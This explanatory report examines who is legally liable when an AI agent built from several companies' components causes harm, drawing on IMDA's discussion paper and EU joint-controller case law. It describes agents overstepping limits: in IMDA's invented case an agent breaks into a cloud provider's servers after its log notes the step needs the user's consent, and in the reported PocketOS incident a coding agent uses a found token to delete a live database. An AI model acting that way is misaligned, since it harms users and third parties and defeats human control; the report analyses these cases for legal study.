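# Who answers for an AI agent assembled from many providers' components

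## What parts make up an AI agent, and who supplies them?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human involvement. Besides recommending a restaurant, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the restaurant's website and reserve a table. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote with a working group of over twenty lawyers, academics and industry representatives, names two core components. One is a large language model, which plans and reasons. The other is a set of tools, usually conventional code, that the agent uses to search the web, query a database or operate a browser.

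Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a single company rarely builds or runs an entire AI agent. When an agent harms someone, several companies may therefore have influenced the outcome without any of them fully controlling it, and a court or legislature has to decide which of them must answer. European data protection law already addresses divided influence through its doctrine of joint controllers, under which a party that only partly decides why and how to process personal data may still have to answer for the processing.

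### The roles

The model developer trains the AI model that does the agent's planning and reasoning. A tool provider supplies a service or program that the agent can call to act, such as a browser controller or a payment interface. The orchestrator builds and runs the software that combines the model, tools, instructions and permissions into one agent. IMDA calls this party the "system provider", and its longer working list has separate entries for firms that offer agent-building platforms or manage workflows for clients. The deployer puts the agent to work for its own purposes, and the user gives it a task. A third party is someone harmed by the agent who neither supplied nor used it.

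One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent and runs the software around it. A bank that builds an agent for its own back office is both orchestrator and deployer.

### One task, step by step

Suppose that a user asks a personal assistant agent to book a place in a class, and that nothing goes wrong.

1. The user types the instruction. She sets the goal, can add limits ("ask me before you pay") and may be able to watch the agent or stop it. She normally cannot read the orchestrator's standing instructions, and she cannot alter the model's training.

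2. The orchestrator's software combines her request with those standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of the task so far, and sends the bundle to the model. The orchestrator chooses the tools, the permissions and the points at which the software must wait for a person's approval. It can test the model, but it cannot rewrite the behaviour that training produced.

3. The model returns text: a plan, and a request for one particular action, such as opening the booking page. The model developer influenced this reply long before, through its choice of training data and safety measures. If it runs the model on its own servers it can also cut a customer off, a power it lacks over a model that others have downloaded. It does not control what users ask or how an orchestrator connects the model to other software.

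4. The orchestrator's software reads the request and, if its rules allow, calls the tool. Here text turns into action. With a browser tool, the model picks a point on a screenshot and the tool provider's program clicks there. The tool provider wrote that program and sets its access controls and rate limits. It has no say in when an agent will call the tool, and it may know nothing of the purpose.

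5. The tool sends back a result, perhaps a new screenshot or an error message. The orchestrator's software can reject the result or add it to the record and return everything to the model, which proposes the next action. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or someone halts it.

If an agent has a deployer, the deployer does most of its work before the agent starts running. It chooses what the agent will be used for, decides which of its own data the agent may read, change or delete, and sets procedures for human oversight. How much else it can change depends on whether it commissioned the agent or bought it off the shelf.

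Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes through a similar cycle and asks who could have refused at each point. The model's reply is a proposal that the orchestrator's software need not act on, so Burgess places the main responsibility for the agent's conduct with its owner, and the final responsibility for using the service at all with the user. This is an engineer's account of causes and has no legal authority, but it is useful for identifying who could have stopped a given step. However, an orchestrator can refuse a harmful proposal only if its software, or a person watching, recognises the harm in time, which is often difficult. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered was an earlier tool call, and that another company may hold the logs.

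### Shared connections and shared models

Orchestrators increasingly attach tools through common standards, the most widespread being the Model Context Protocol. A tool provider, or a third party building on the provider's service, sets up a "server" that lists the available functions in a standard format. Any agent software that supports the protocol can then connect to the server and call those functions. This makes it easy to combine components from companies that have never dealt with one another, but the protocol does not determine whether a particular call is wise.

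*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thirty prominent agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025 and found that twenty supported the protocol. Nearly all of the thirty rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and only those three companies and Chinese developers run models of their own. Nine products let customers choose among models from different developers, so the model developer can vary from one customer to the next. The survey covers widely used, general-purpose products and leaves out specialised ones, and the market has changed in the year since.

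Staufer and colleagues also compared how much of an agent its seller controls. OpenAI controls much of ChatGPT Agent because it supplies both the model and the surrounding software. HubSpot's Breeze product lets businesses configure agents from templates. HubSpot runs the orchestration but uses OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. Those customers cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every way they will use the agents. All the companies compared have at most limited control over what happens when an agent interacts with outside tools.

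### The midnight booking

IMDA's working group tested its ideas on an invented case, which this report uses as its example from here on. Company Y offers the public a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. In its terms, Y permits everyday errands, forbids illegal uses, and warns that the agent may take unexpected actions, for which the user remains responsible.

A user named Alice gives the agent a secure link to a document containing her name, telephone number and the details of a credit card with a set payment limit. Cloud provider Z hosts the document. Alice adds her own safeguard to every new task by requiring the agent to ask before it takes any high-impact action, makes a purchase or opens sensitive data that she has not already cleared.

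One day she tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance then, which its service agreement allows, so the agent cannot reach the document. The agent breaks into Z's servers to get it, although Z has industry-standard security measures in place. The intrusion causes Z further downtime and financial loss. It also exposes other customers' documents to the public, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves.

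The agent's reasoning log makes the case harder. It shows that the model labeled the break-in a high-impact step that would ordinarily require Alice's consent, then went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. The browser tool worked correctly throughout, in that it carried out the actions the model selected. Z and the strangers now want compensation.

The case has no deployer. The working group briefly considered treating Alice as one because she set goals and limits, but decided to keep her as the user. The following variant, written for this report rather than taken from IMDA, adds a deployer. A booking firm licenses Y's agent and offers it to its customers, including Alice, so that they will book more classes through the firm. The firm decides what the agent is for and which customer details it may use. Everything else happens as before. The model developer, tool provider,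 orchestrator and deployer are then four separate businesses.

### The deleted database

A real incident shows the same division of parts. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. IMDA cites the Guardian's report of the deletion as an example of an agent causing damage despite safeguards. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company was Railway.

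The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a digital key to PocketOS's account at Railway, and used it to order Railway's system to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took about nine seconds. Some rental firms could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car.

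PocketOS and its host, Railway, largely agree on how the deletion happened. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the entire account, the broadest level available, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway delayed such deletions by 48 hours when they were made on its website, but carried them out at once when other software requested them through its programming interface (API). Railway had documented this. In its support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that the documentation described deletion through the API as permanent. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post saved on Readwise that the company had created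 its token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if it had known what else the token could do.

Afterwards Crane blamed both suppliers' products and said that PocketOS had consulted lawyers. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a fully authorised token on an outdated route. Railway nonetheless restored the data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had addressed its part in the affair. According to Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026), many people online blamed Crane entirely. Outsiders could easily lose track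 of who made what, and Leib's report itself describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, though the two were separate companies.

| Role | IMDA's case | Booking-firm variant | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Unnamed | Unnamed | Anthropic |
| Tool provider | Maker of the browser controller | Maker of the browser controller | Railway, loosely |
| Orchestrator | Company Y | Company Y | Cursor |
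| Deployer | None | The booking firm | PocketOS |
| User | Alice | Alice, as the firm's customer | PocketOS |
| Third parties | Z and the strangers | Z and the strangers | Rental firms and their customers |

Railway fits its row only loosely because the agent reached the deletion command with a key it had found, and Crane says PocketOS never meant the key for that purpose. In that respect Railway resembles Z, which supplied no part of the agent but whose systems agents use. PocketOS was both the deployer and a victim.

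### The vocabulary of liability

An AI agent is not a legal person. It has no money and nobody can sue it, so the question is which person or company answers for what it did. IMDA's working group started from the position that an agent cannot meaningfully be held accountable, though Burgess can imagine societies one day treating advanced agents like minors, and later like responsible individuals.

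Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where care was owed. To succeed in a negligence claim against Company Y, Z would have to show that Y owed it reasonable care, that Y failed to take it, and that this failure caused a kind of loss Y could reasonably have foreseen. Strict liability does not require proof of fault. IMDA's example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner can be liable for such an escape without having been careless. The claimant must still prove the damage and its cause and, in a claim over a faulty product, the defect.

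Three further terms apply when more than one party is liable. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one liable party. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Contribution is a claim by a party that paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others.

The choice matters most when a liable party cannot pay. Suppose, in the booking-firm variant, that Z loses $100,000 and a court sets Company Y's share at 50 per cent, the model developer's at 30 and the booking firm's at 20, but Y is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, Z can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which can then claim $20,000 in contribution from the booking firm, but its $50,000 claim against Y is worthless. Unless the law spreads Y's unpaid share, the developer bears $80,000 of the loss despite its 30 per cent share. Under proportionate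 liability, Z collects $30,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the booking firm, and bears the other $50,000 itself.

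## How can partial influence make a party a joint controller?

A court must determine which parties are liable before it can divide a loss among them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a party can be answerable as a joint controller even if it never saw the personal data, signed no contract, or could not change the terms on which another company processed the data.

### The definitions

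Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing as any operation on such data, including collection, storage, disclosure and erasure. In the midnight booking, Alice's name, telephone number and card details are personal data, and retrieving them from the document is processing.

Under Article 4(7), a controller is a person or body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The purposes are the reasons for the processing, and the means are the essential choices about how it happens, such as which data to collect and from whom. Under Article 4(8), a processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll firm does when it calculates wages on an employer's instructions. If a processor starts to determine purposes and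 means itself, it becomes a controller for that processing under Article 28(10).

Under Article 26(1), two or more controllers who "jointly determine the purposes and means of processing" are joint controllers. They must agree transparently on who will meet which obligations, especially those owed to the people whose data they process. The article does not specify how large a party's share in the decision must be, or whether the parties must have planned anything together.

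The Court filled that gap in six judgments between 2018 and 2025. It decided the first three under a 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the directive defined "controller" in almost the same words, and the Court relies on those judgments when it applies the GDPR. Each case began when a national court asked how to interpret EU law. National courts decide the facts, so several of the findings below depended on points that the national court still had to check. In all six judgments, the Court reads "controller" broadly, reasoning that this gives people effective and complete protection.

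### Building on another company's platform

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a Facebook fan page, which a business can use to present itself to Facebook members and other visitors. When someone opened the page, Facebook placed a cookie (a small file with a unique code that stayed active for two years) on their device. Facebook used the information to improve its advertising. It also compiled statistics about the page's visitors, which the company could get for free. Neither Facebook nor the company told visitors about any of this, and in November 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page.

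The company answered that it had not commissioned Facebook to process anything and could not influence what Facebook did. German courts at three levels agreed that it was not a controller. Facebook wrote the non-negotiable conditions of use, installed the cookies and kept the data, while the company received only anonymous figures.

In *Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz Schleswig-Holstein v Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein GmbH* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company with a fan page on Facebook was a joint controller with Facebook, though it accepted that Facebook was the main decision-maker. By creating the page, the company had given Facebook the opportunity to place cookies on visitors' devices, including those of people without a Facebook account. The administrator of a fan page also sets parameters that affect the processing. It can use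 Facebook's filters to choose the criteria for the statistics and to designate the categories of people whose data Facebook will use. It can ask for visitors' ages, occupations or buying habits to target its offers. The Court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller.

The judgment left some doubt about whether the opportunity or the parameters mattered more. The Court mentioned only the parameters in its conclusion, which suggests that the opportunity alone would not have been enough. That reading became hard to defend a year later, when the Court ruled on a website operator that had no such parameters to set.

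Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. According to 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, a case summary from a barristers' chambers, the button caused each visitor's browser to send Facebook the visitor's IP address and browser data. This happened whether or not the visitor clicked the button, was a Facebook member or knew about the transfer. A consumer organisation sought an injunction. Fashion ID argued that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it, according to a summary by the advertising association IAB Europe, which later became a party to a similar case.

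The Court rejected half of that defence. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), the operator of such a website can be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting the data and transmitting them to Facebook, but in principle is not a controller for what Facebook alone does with them afterwards. Fashion ID had chosen to embed the button, and Facebook would not otherwise have received these data from its website. The retailer also had its own reason for embedding the button, which made its goods more visible on Facebook. This one design decision therefore gave it enough influence to be a joint controller, at least for collecting and transmitting the data.

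### No access, no instructions, no contract

The Jehovah's Witnesses Community in Finland had much less connection to the data processing than Facebook's partners, who at least had a technical one. Its members preach door to door and take notes without the knowledge or consent of the people they meet, as a memory aid for later visits. The notes may record a stranger's name, address, family circumstances and religious beliefs. In 2013 Finland's Data Protection Board prohibited the community from collecting or processing such data unless it met the legal requirements. The board regarded the community and its members as joint controllers.

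The community replied that it did not require anyone to take notes, and that it did not know what the notes contained or who had written them. Members decided for themselves whether to write anything down and what to do with it. The only data the community's congregations received was a list of people who wanted no more visits. However, the community organised the preaching. It drew maps to divide the territory among preachers, kept records of the preachers and the publications they distributed, and had printed guidance on note-taking in at least one of its magazines. It had also supplied forms for the notes, but stopped after the Data Protection Supervisor recommended it do so.

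In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018) the Court held that the community could be a joint controller on these facts. The notes helped to spread the faith, which was the community's own aim, and the community knew in general terms that members were taking them. It took part in determining the purposes and means of the processing by organising, coordinating and encouraging the preaching. The Court also stated the principle, in wording it has used since, that a party may be a controller if it "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and so participates in determining the purposes and means. The party does not need to have access to the data or to have given written instructions.

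The community had less direct influence over the processing than a fan page's operator has. Every visit to Wirtschaftsakademie's page set off the processing automatically, whereas a preacher could finish a round without taking any notes. The community was linked to the notes because it ran the preaching during which members took them, and it stood to benefit.

The Court went further under the GDPR in *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023). In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister instructed the director of the National Public Health Centre to arrange the immediate purchase of an IT system for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Someone writing on the centre's behalf told the company IT sprendimai sėkmei (ITSS) that the centre had chosen it to create a mobile app. Several of the centre's employees then emailed ITSS about the wording of the app's questions. The app appeared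 in Google's and Apple's app shops in early April and ran until 26 May, and 3,802 people used it and entered personal details. The centre ended the purchasing procedure for lack of money and never bought the app, and no public contract existed.

The data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre then argued that ITSS was the sole controller, while ITSS argued that it had been only a processor acting on the centre's instructions.

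The Court considered that the centre had in principle taken part in determining the purposes and means of the processing. The centre had commissioned the app to help it manage the pandemic, had envisaged that the app would process users' data, and had played an active part in deciding the app's questions. The Court took this view even though the centre had processed no data itself, had no contract with ITSS, had not acquired the app and had not authorised its release. The app's privacy policy named the centre as a controller, but the Court would give that weight only if the centre had expressly or implicitly consented to being named.

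Under the Court's ruling, the centre could avoid being a controller only if it had expressly objected before the app became available to the public, because the processing that followed would then not have been on its behalf. The Lithuanian court had to establish whether it had objected in time. The centre asked ITSS to remove all mention of it from the app, but only on 15 May, almost six weeks after the release, so that request by itself came too late.

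The Court did not settle whether ITSS was a controller. The Lithuanian court had observed that nobody expected ITSS to pursue any goal other than payment for its work. An interest in payment is a weak basis for calling it a controller, because every commercial processor has one. A contractor like ITSS becomes a controller if it decides for itself why or how to use the data.

### Writing the rules and hosting the content

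The last two judgments concern organisations that supplied a framework in which others acted. IAB Europe, which represents online advertising companies, set up the Transparency and Consent Framework to pass website visitors' choices about tracking to the many companies that may bid to show them an advertisement. Software that follows the framework records each visitor's preferences in a string of characters, the TC String, which the participating companies can read. IAB Europe had no access to the personal data that its members processed.

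The Court ruled that a sectoral organisation can be a joint controller if it proposes to its members a framework with binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and disseminating personal data about consent (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). It must also influence the processing for its own purposes, and thereby determine the purposes and means jointly with its members. In its own account of the case, IAB Europe reports that the Court saw such a purpose in the association's interest in promoting the trade in advertising space. IAB Europe summarises its position as "Yes, if certain circumstances are met", because the Belgian Market Court still had to verify the facts.

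IAB Europe's rules covered the handling of the data itself. This ruling would be harder to apply to a body that published only a file format and let its members decide what to record and whom to send it to.

In Russmedia, which the Court decided on 2 December 2025, the framework was publi24.ro, a website run by Russmedia Digital where people in Romania advertise goods and services. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2018 someone posted an advertisement there claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number, and she had agreed to none of it. Russmedia took it down within an hour of her request. By then it had appeared on other websites, where it remained visible, according to PwC's *Responsibility of online marketplace operator for processing data contained in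 advertisements* (2025).

The Court held that Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers, although Russmedia did not write the advertisement and, as Päivi Korpisaari points out in Lov og Data (2026), did not share the advertiser's unlawful intentions. Russmedia influenced the means of processing through its site. According to Hayes Solicitors' *CJEU Clarifies Controller Status of Online Marketplace Operators in Russmedia*, it organised the creation, display and sharing of advertisements and opened them to an unlimited public.

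It was harder to establish that Russmedia had purposes of its own, because a host might say that it publishes only for its customers. The Court looked at Russmedia's terms of use. Lorna Woods explains in EU Law Analysis' *Image rights and false claims* (2025) that these gave the company "considerable freedom to exploit the information" on the marketplace, including a right to use what people published there. The Court took this as a sign of commercial or advertising purposes beyond the service to the advertiser. It relied on rights that Russmedia had reserved in general, not on any use Russmedia had made of the woman's photographs. A host with narrower terms might have a better argument, but it would still have to explain its influence over how advertisements appear and spread.

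Russmedia's quick removal of the advertisement was not a sufficient defence. Under the ruling, which the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces in *CJEU Case C-492/23*, an operator in this position must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal exception. The operator also cannot use the EU's liability exemption for online intermediaries to excuse a breach of these duties.

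The parties' motives also differed more in Russmedia than in the earlier cases. Facebook and Fashion ID both gained commercially from the Like button, and the preachers shared their community's faith. Russmedia wanted to run a profitable marketplace, whereas the advertiser apparently wanted to injure someone. Parties can therefore be joint controllers without sharing a motive, so long as both help to determine the same processing, in this case the ad's publication.

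### The working test

Each party must first meet the definition of a controller itself, as the Court stressed in the Lithuanian case. To do so, it must actually influence the purposes and means of the processing, and do so for its own purposes. The table shows how this test applied to the six parties, and how much they could lack and still qualify.

| Judgment | Party | Its own purpose | What it lacked |
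|---|---|---|---|
| Wirtschaftsakademie (2018) | Administrator of a Facebook page | Promoting its activities | Access to visitors' data, and any say over Facebook's terms |
| Jehovah's Witnesses (2018) | Religious community | Spreading its faith | Access to members' notes, apart from the list of refusals |
| Fashion ID (2019) | Website operator | Publicity for its goods | Control over Facebook's later use of the data |
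| Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras (2023) | Public health body | Managing the pandemic | A contract, ownership of the app and any handling of the data |
| IAB Europe (2024) | Industry association | Promoting the trade in advertising space | Access to the data its members processed |
| Russmedia (2025) | Marketplace operator | Commercial use of advertisements | Authorship of the advertisement, and the advertiser's intentions |

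The parties must also have determined the purposes and means jointly. They can do so through a common decision, as when two companies plan a shared customer database, or through converging decisions that each takes separately. The Court held that converging decisions must complement each other so that each has a tangible impact on the purposes and means. Facebook's decision to build a button that collects data and Fashion ID's decision to put it on a web page fit this description. Neither decision alone would have sent the data of Fashion ID's visitors to Facebook.

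The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gives a practical way to recognise converging decisions in its Guidelines 07/2020. It asks whether the processing would be possible without each party helping to determine the purposes and means, in the sense that their contributions are inseparable. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but authorities use them.

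The Board's question works well for the fan page and the Like button. It works less well for the Jehovah's Witnesses, since a preacher could presumably take notes without the community's maps or magazines. The question can also cover too many parties if it considers only whether the processing could have happened without them. A visitor's internet provider is as necessary to the Like button as Fashion ID is, and the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had warned in that case against defining joint control so broadly. The internet provider is not a joint controller because it takes no part in deciding why or how Facebook collects the data. An indispensable processor is not a joint controller either, so long as it works only for the controller's purposes. The Board's question is therefore best used to check the Court's criteria, not to replace them.

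A party can be a joint controller without having a contract with the others. Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an arrangement, but the Court explained that this duty follows from their status and is not a condition of it. Otherwise companies could escape joint control by not putting anything in writing. The Court has also held since Wirtschaftsakademie that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data.

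In Russmedia, the Court applied this test to a new kind of party without changing its main elements. Matheson's *GDPR Liability of Online Marketplaces for User Published Advertisements* notes that the Court followed Fashion ID in not requiring joint decisions. *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*, from Greenberg Traurig, also describes converging and complementary influence as established doctrine. Under that doctrine, the parties don't need identical decision-making power or equal access to the data.

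### Operation by operation

A party is a joint controller only of the operations whose purposes and means it helped to determine, not of everything its partner does with the same data. Applying the test therefore requires dividing the processing into steps and asking who decided why and how each step would happen.

In Fashion ID, the website operator's responsibility as a controller covered only the collection of the data and their transmission to Facebook. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *Website operators using the Facebook Like button are joint controllers with Facebook*, calls the Court's approach "granular". Suppose Facebook later combined a visitor's data with other records and drew a damaging conclusion about her. Fashion ID would not normally be responsible for that as a controller, even though the data came from its website. It would still be responsible if it had collected or sent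 the data unlawfully.

The Court made a similar distinction for IAB Europe. The association could be a joint controller when members recorded people's preferences in a TC String under its rules. Members and other companies might then use those preferences for other purposes, such as targeted advertising. According to ICLR, which publishes law reports for England and Wales, IAB Europe would be a controller of that later processing only if it had also influenced the purposes and means of that processing. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reads the ruling the same way. Rules that made the later processing easier were not enough by themselves.

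It is not always clear where one operation ends and the next begins. The GDPR defines processing as an operation or a "set of operations", so a court can divide the same events finely or coarsely. A finer division leaves a party with early influence responsible for less. In Wirtschaftsakademie, a year before Fashion ID, the Court described the collection of visitors' data and Facebook's use of them for statistics and advertising together as the processing at issue. It held the page administrator jointly responsible for that processing, although it noted that parties may be involved at different stages. The facts differ from those in Fashion ID because the administrator could influence the statistics that Facebook produced from the data, but this does not fully explain why the administrator should share responsibility for Facebook's advertising system.

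### Joint but not equal

Even within a single operation, joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. The Court said this in Wirtschaftsakademie and repeated it in the Jehovah's Witnesses case a month later and again in 2023. The parties may be involved to different degrees, so an authority or court must assess each one's level of responsibility in light of all the relevant circumstances. The Court has not given a formula for this assessment or ranked those circumstances.

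The Lithuanian authority fined the centre four times as much as ITSS, which may partly reflect their different degrees of responsibility. Article 83 of the GDPR lists the degree of responsibility as a factor in setting a fine. The difference between the fines does not measure influence, though, because the article lists ten other factors, including the gravity of the breach and any earlier breaches.

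The smaller partner's responsibility does not always shrink, either. In Wirtschaftsakademie, the Court thought the page administrator's responsibility appeared even greater towards visitors without a Facebook account, because simply opening the page started the processing of their data. These visitors had no relationship with Facebook through which they might have learned of the practice, and the administrator's page had brought them to Facebook. An unequal share of responsibility also does not mean an injured person can claim only that share from each party, since the GDPR has separate rules on compensation and on contribution between controllers.

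## What must each joint controller do and pay?

A joint controller must comply with the GDPR, but its status alone imposes no further burden. If a breach harms someone, a joint controller may have to pay the victim's whole loss, and may then recover most of it from its partner. There are therefore four separate questions: whether a company is a joint controller, what it must do, what it owes the victim, and how much of the loss it finally bears.

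In a hypothetical case, a hotel and a travel agency set up a shared customer database. They decide together what it is for and which data it will hold, so they are joint controllers. They agree that the agency will handle security and the hotel will handle customers' requests. Thieves later copy card details from the database, and one customer loses €10,000.

### The arrangement between the controllers

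Article 26 requires the hotel and the agency to divide their tasks in a transparent arrangement, unless EU or national law has already done so. It specifically mentions two tasks: responding when people exercise their rights, for example by asking for a copy of their data, and telling people who the controllers are and why they use the data. In *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), the European Data Protection Board advises controllers to cover their other obligations too, including securing data, reporting breaches and using processors. The GDPR prescribes no form for the arrangement, but the Board recommends a binding contract so that one controller can hold the other liable for neglecting a task it took on.

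The division should reflect who is able to do what, and it need not be equal. For example, a company that already communicates with customers may be the best one to inform them. However, the parties cannot divide up every obligation. Each needs a legal basis for its processing and must keep its own records, and the EDPB considers that controllers using a shared system must both ensure that it is secure. The hotel can leave the daily security work to the agency, but it must still make sure that the work is done.

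One partner may be much stronger than the other, as Facebook was in relation to the company with the fan page. The Board accepts that this can complicate an agreement, but the Board does not excuse the weaker party from its obligations.

The arrangement binds only the controllers. Under Article 26(3) of the GDPR, people may exercise their rights "in respect of and against each of the controllers", whatever the arrangement provides. A customer who wants a copy of her data can ask the agency, even if the hotel has agreed to handle such requests. The EDPB recommends that the agency forward her request, because making her start again with the hotel would be an excessive burden. She never signed the arrangement, and the two companies cannot contract away her rights. The arrangement does not bind data protection authorities either, so they can approach whichever controller they choose.

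Joint controllers who fail to make an arrangement breach Article 26 of the GDPR, but the breach does not make everything they do with the data unlawful. Härting's *Good things come in threes*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the Court of Justice drew this distinction in Case C-60/22. The breach is not the kind of "unlawful processing" that entitles a person to have data erased or its use restricted. An authority can still fine the controllers for it.

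### Must they publish it?

Article 26(2) also requires joint controllers to make the "essence" of their arrangement available to the people whose data they process. The article does not specify how, and in the pending case C-287/26 a German court has asked the Court of Justice whether they must put it online.

It concerns a lawyer in Duisburg who advertised on anwalt.de, a directory of legal services. According to PPC Land (2026), a debt-collection association complained that on 18 March 2025 visitors to his profile page could not find the essence of his arrangement with the platform. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority regards the two as joint controllers for some functions of the profile, such as messaging. Once a potential client's message reaches the lawyer and they begin discussing an engagement, he alone is the controller. The lawyer argues that he has to supply the essence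 only to people who ask for it.

German data protection authorities disagree about whether Article 26(2) of the GDPR requires joint controllers to publish the essence of their arrangement. Other GDPR provisions require certain documents to be available "on request", or require controllers or authorities to publicise them, but Article 26(2) does neither. North Rhine-Westphalia's authority concludes from the lack of a publicity requirement that there is no duty to publish, and three other German authorities agree. A fifth concludes that there is a duty, because Article 26(2) doesn't make disclosure depend on a request. The EDPB leaves the method to the controllers and gives a privacy policy and disclosure on request as examples.

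The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court has asked the Court of Justice whether the essence of the joint controllers' arrangement must be available on the website itself, or at least on another site reached from it by a clearly marked link. The Düsseldorf court decided to refer the question on 24 February 2026, and the Court of Justice received it on 4 April. The Official Journal published it on 27 July, according to MLex's *German court refers joint data controllers' transparency question to ECJ* (2026). PPC Land expected a ruling to take at least 12 to 18 months from the referral, so spring 2027 at the earliest.

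A duty to publish the arrangement would help people find out which company handles what, but Article 26(3) already lets them approach any of the controllers without reading it.

### What the victim must prove

Article 82(1) gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered damage because of an infringement of the GDPR. The customer must prove that someone infringed the regulation, that she suffered damage, and that the infringement caused it. The theft of her card details is not enough on its own.

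The damage can be financial, like her €10,000, or non-material. After hackers broke into the Bulgarian revenue agency's IT system and published data on millions of people, the Court held that fear of misuse can in itself be non-material damage, according to its press release *Cybercrime* (2023). Awards for such damage can be modest. PPC Land reports that German courts awarded between €1,500 and €5,000 per person in cases about Meta's Business Tools, which track people on other companies' websites.

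The Court limited compensation claims in *Case C-526/24* (2026), which concerned a man in Austria who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter. He soon asked for access to his data and claimed compensation when the optician refused. The optician argued that the man did this systematically to obtain money. The Court confirmed that losing control of one's data, or not knowing whether a company has processed them, can be non-material damage. But a claimant must show that he actually suffered such damage, and he cannot recover if the determining cause was his own decision to hand over the data in order to manufacture a claim.

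### When a party escapes liability

Under Article 82(2), any controller involved in the processing is liable for the damage that the unlawful processing causes. Article 82(3) exempts a party that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The customer therefore does not have to find out what went wrong between the hotel and the agency, because each company must prove that it was not responsible to avoid liability.

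The Court has described the role of fault in different ways. Conflict of Laws' *One Two Three Fault* notes that two judgments required only an infringement, damage and a causal link, but that in a third, Case C-667/21, the Court held that a controller could avoid liability by disproving fault. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR*, the Court has since described liability as fault-based, with the same exemption. The severity of the fault does not affect the amount of compensation. The two views differ little for the customer, who does not have to prove fault under either.

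ICLR's report of the Bulgarian case explains that controllers do not have to prevent every breach, so a break-in by criminals does not by itself prove that their security was inadequate. But the break-in does not by itself free a controller from liability either, because the controller must still show that it was in no way responsible.

The hotel probably could not escape liability just by producing the arrangement that makes the agency responsible for security. It would have to show that it was "not in any way" responsible, which is a demanding standard, and it had a security obligation of its own. It would have a better case if it had inspected the database regularly and the agency had secretly switched off a safeguard the day before the theft. If the hotel's own staff had noticed the weakness and told nobody, its case would be very poor.

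Processors are liable in fewer cases than controllers. Suppose the two companies pay a hosting firm to store the database on their instructions. The firm is liable only if it breached an obligation that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or contrary to the controllers' lawful instructions. Processors have their own duty to keep data secure, so the firm could be liable if it left its servers unprotected. If it did its job properly but the controllers had no right to collect the card details, the customer has no claim against it under Article 82.

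### Who pays, and who bears the loss

Article 82(4) makes each responsible party liable for the entire damage when several are involved in the same processing. This is joint and several liability, though the article does not use the term. The article does not mention joint controllers either, and it can also cover a controller and its processor, or two controllers who each fail to prove they were not responsible. It does not cover what one party later does on its own with the data, because that is not the "same processing".

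Suppose the agency left the database without a password and a hotel employee noticed but did nothing. Neither company can avoid liability. A court would hold the agency 70 per cent responsible and the hotel 30 per cent, but the customer can still demand the full €10,000 from the hotel.

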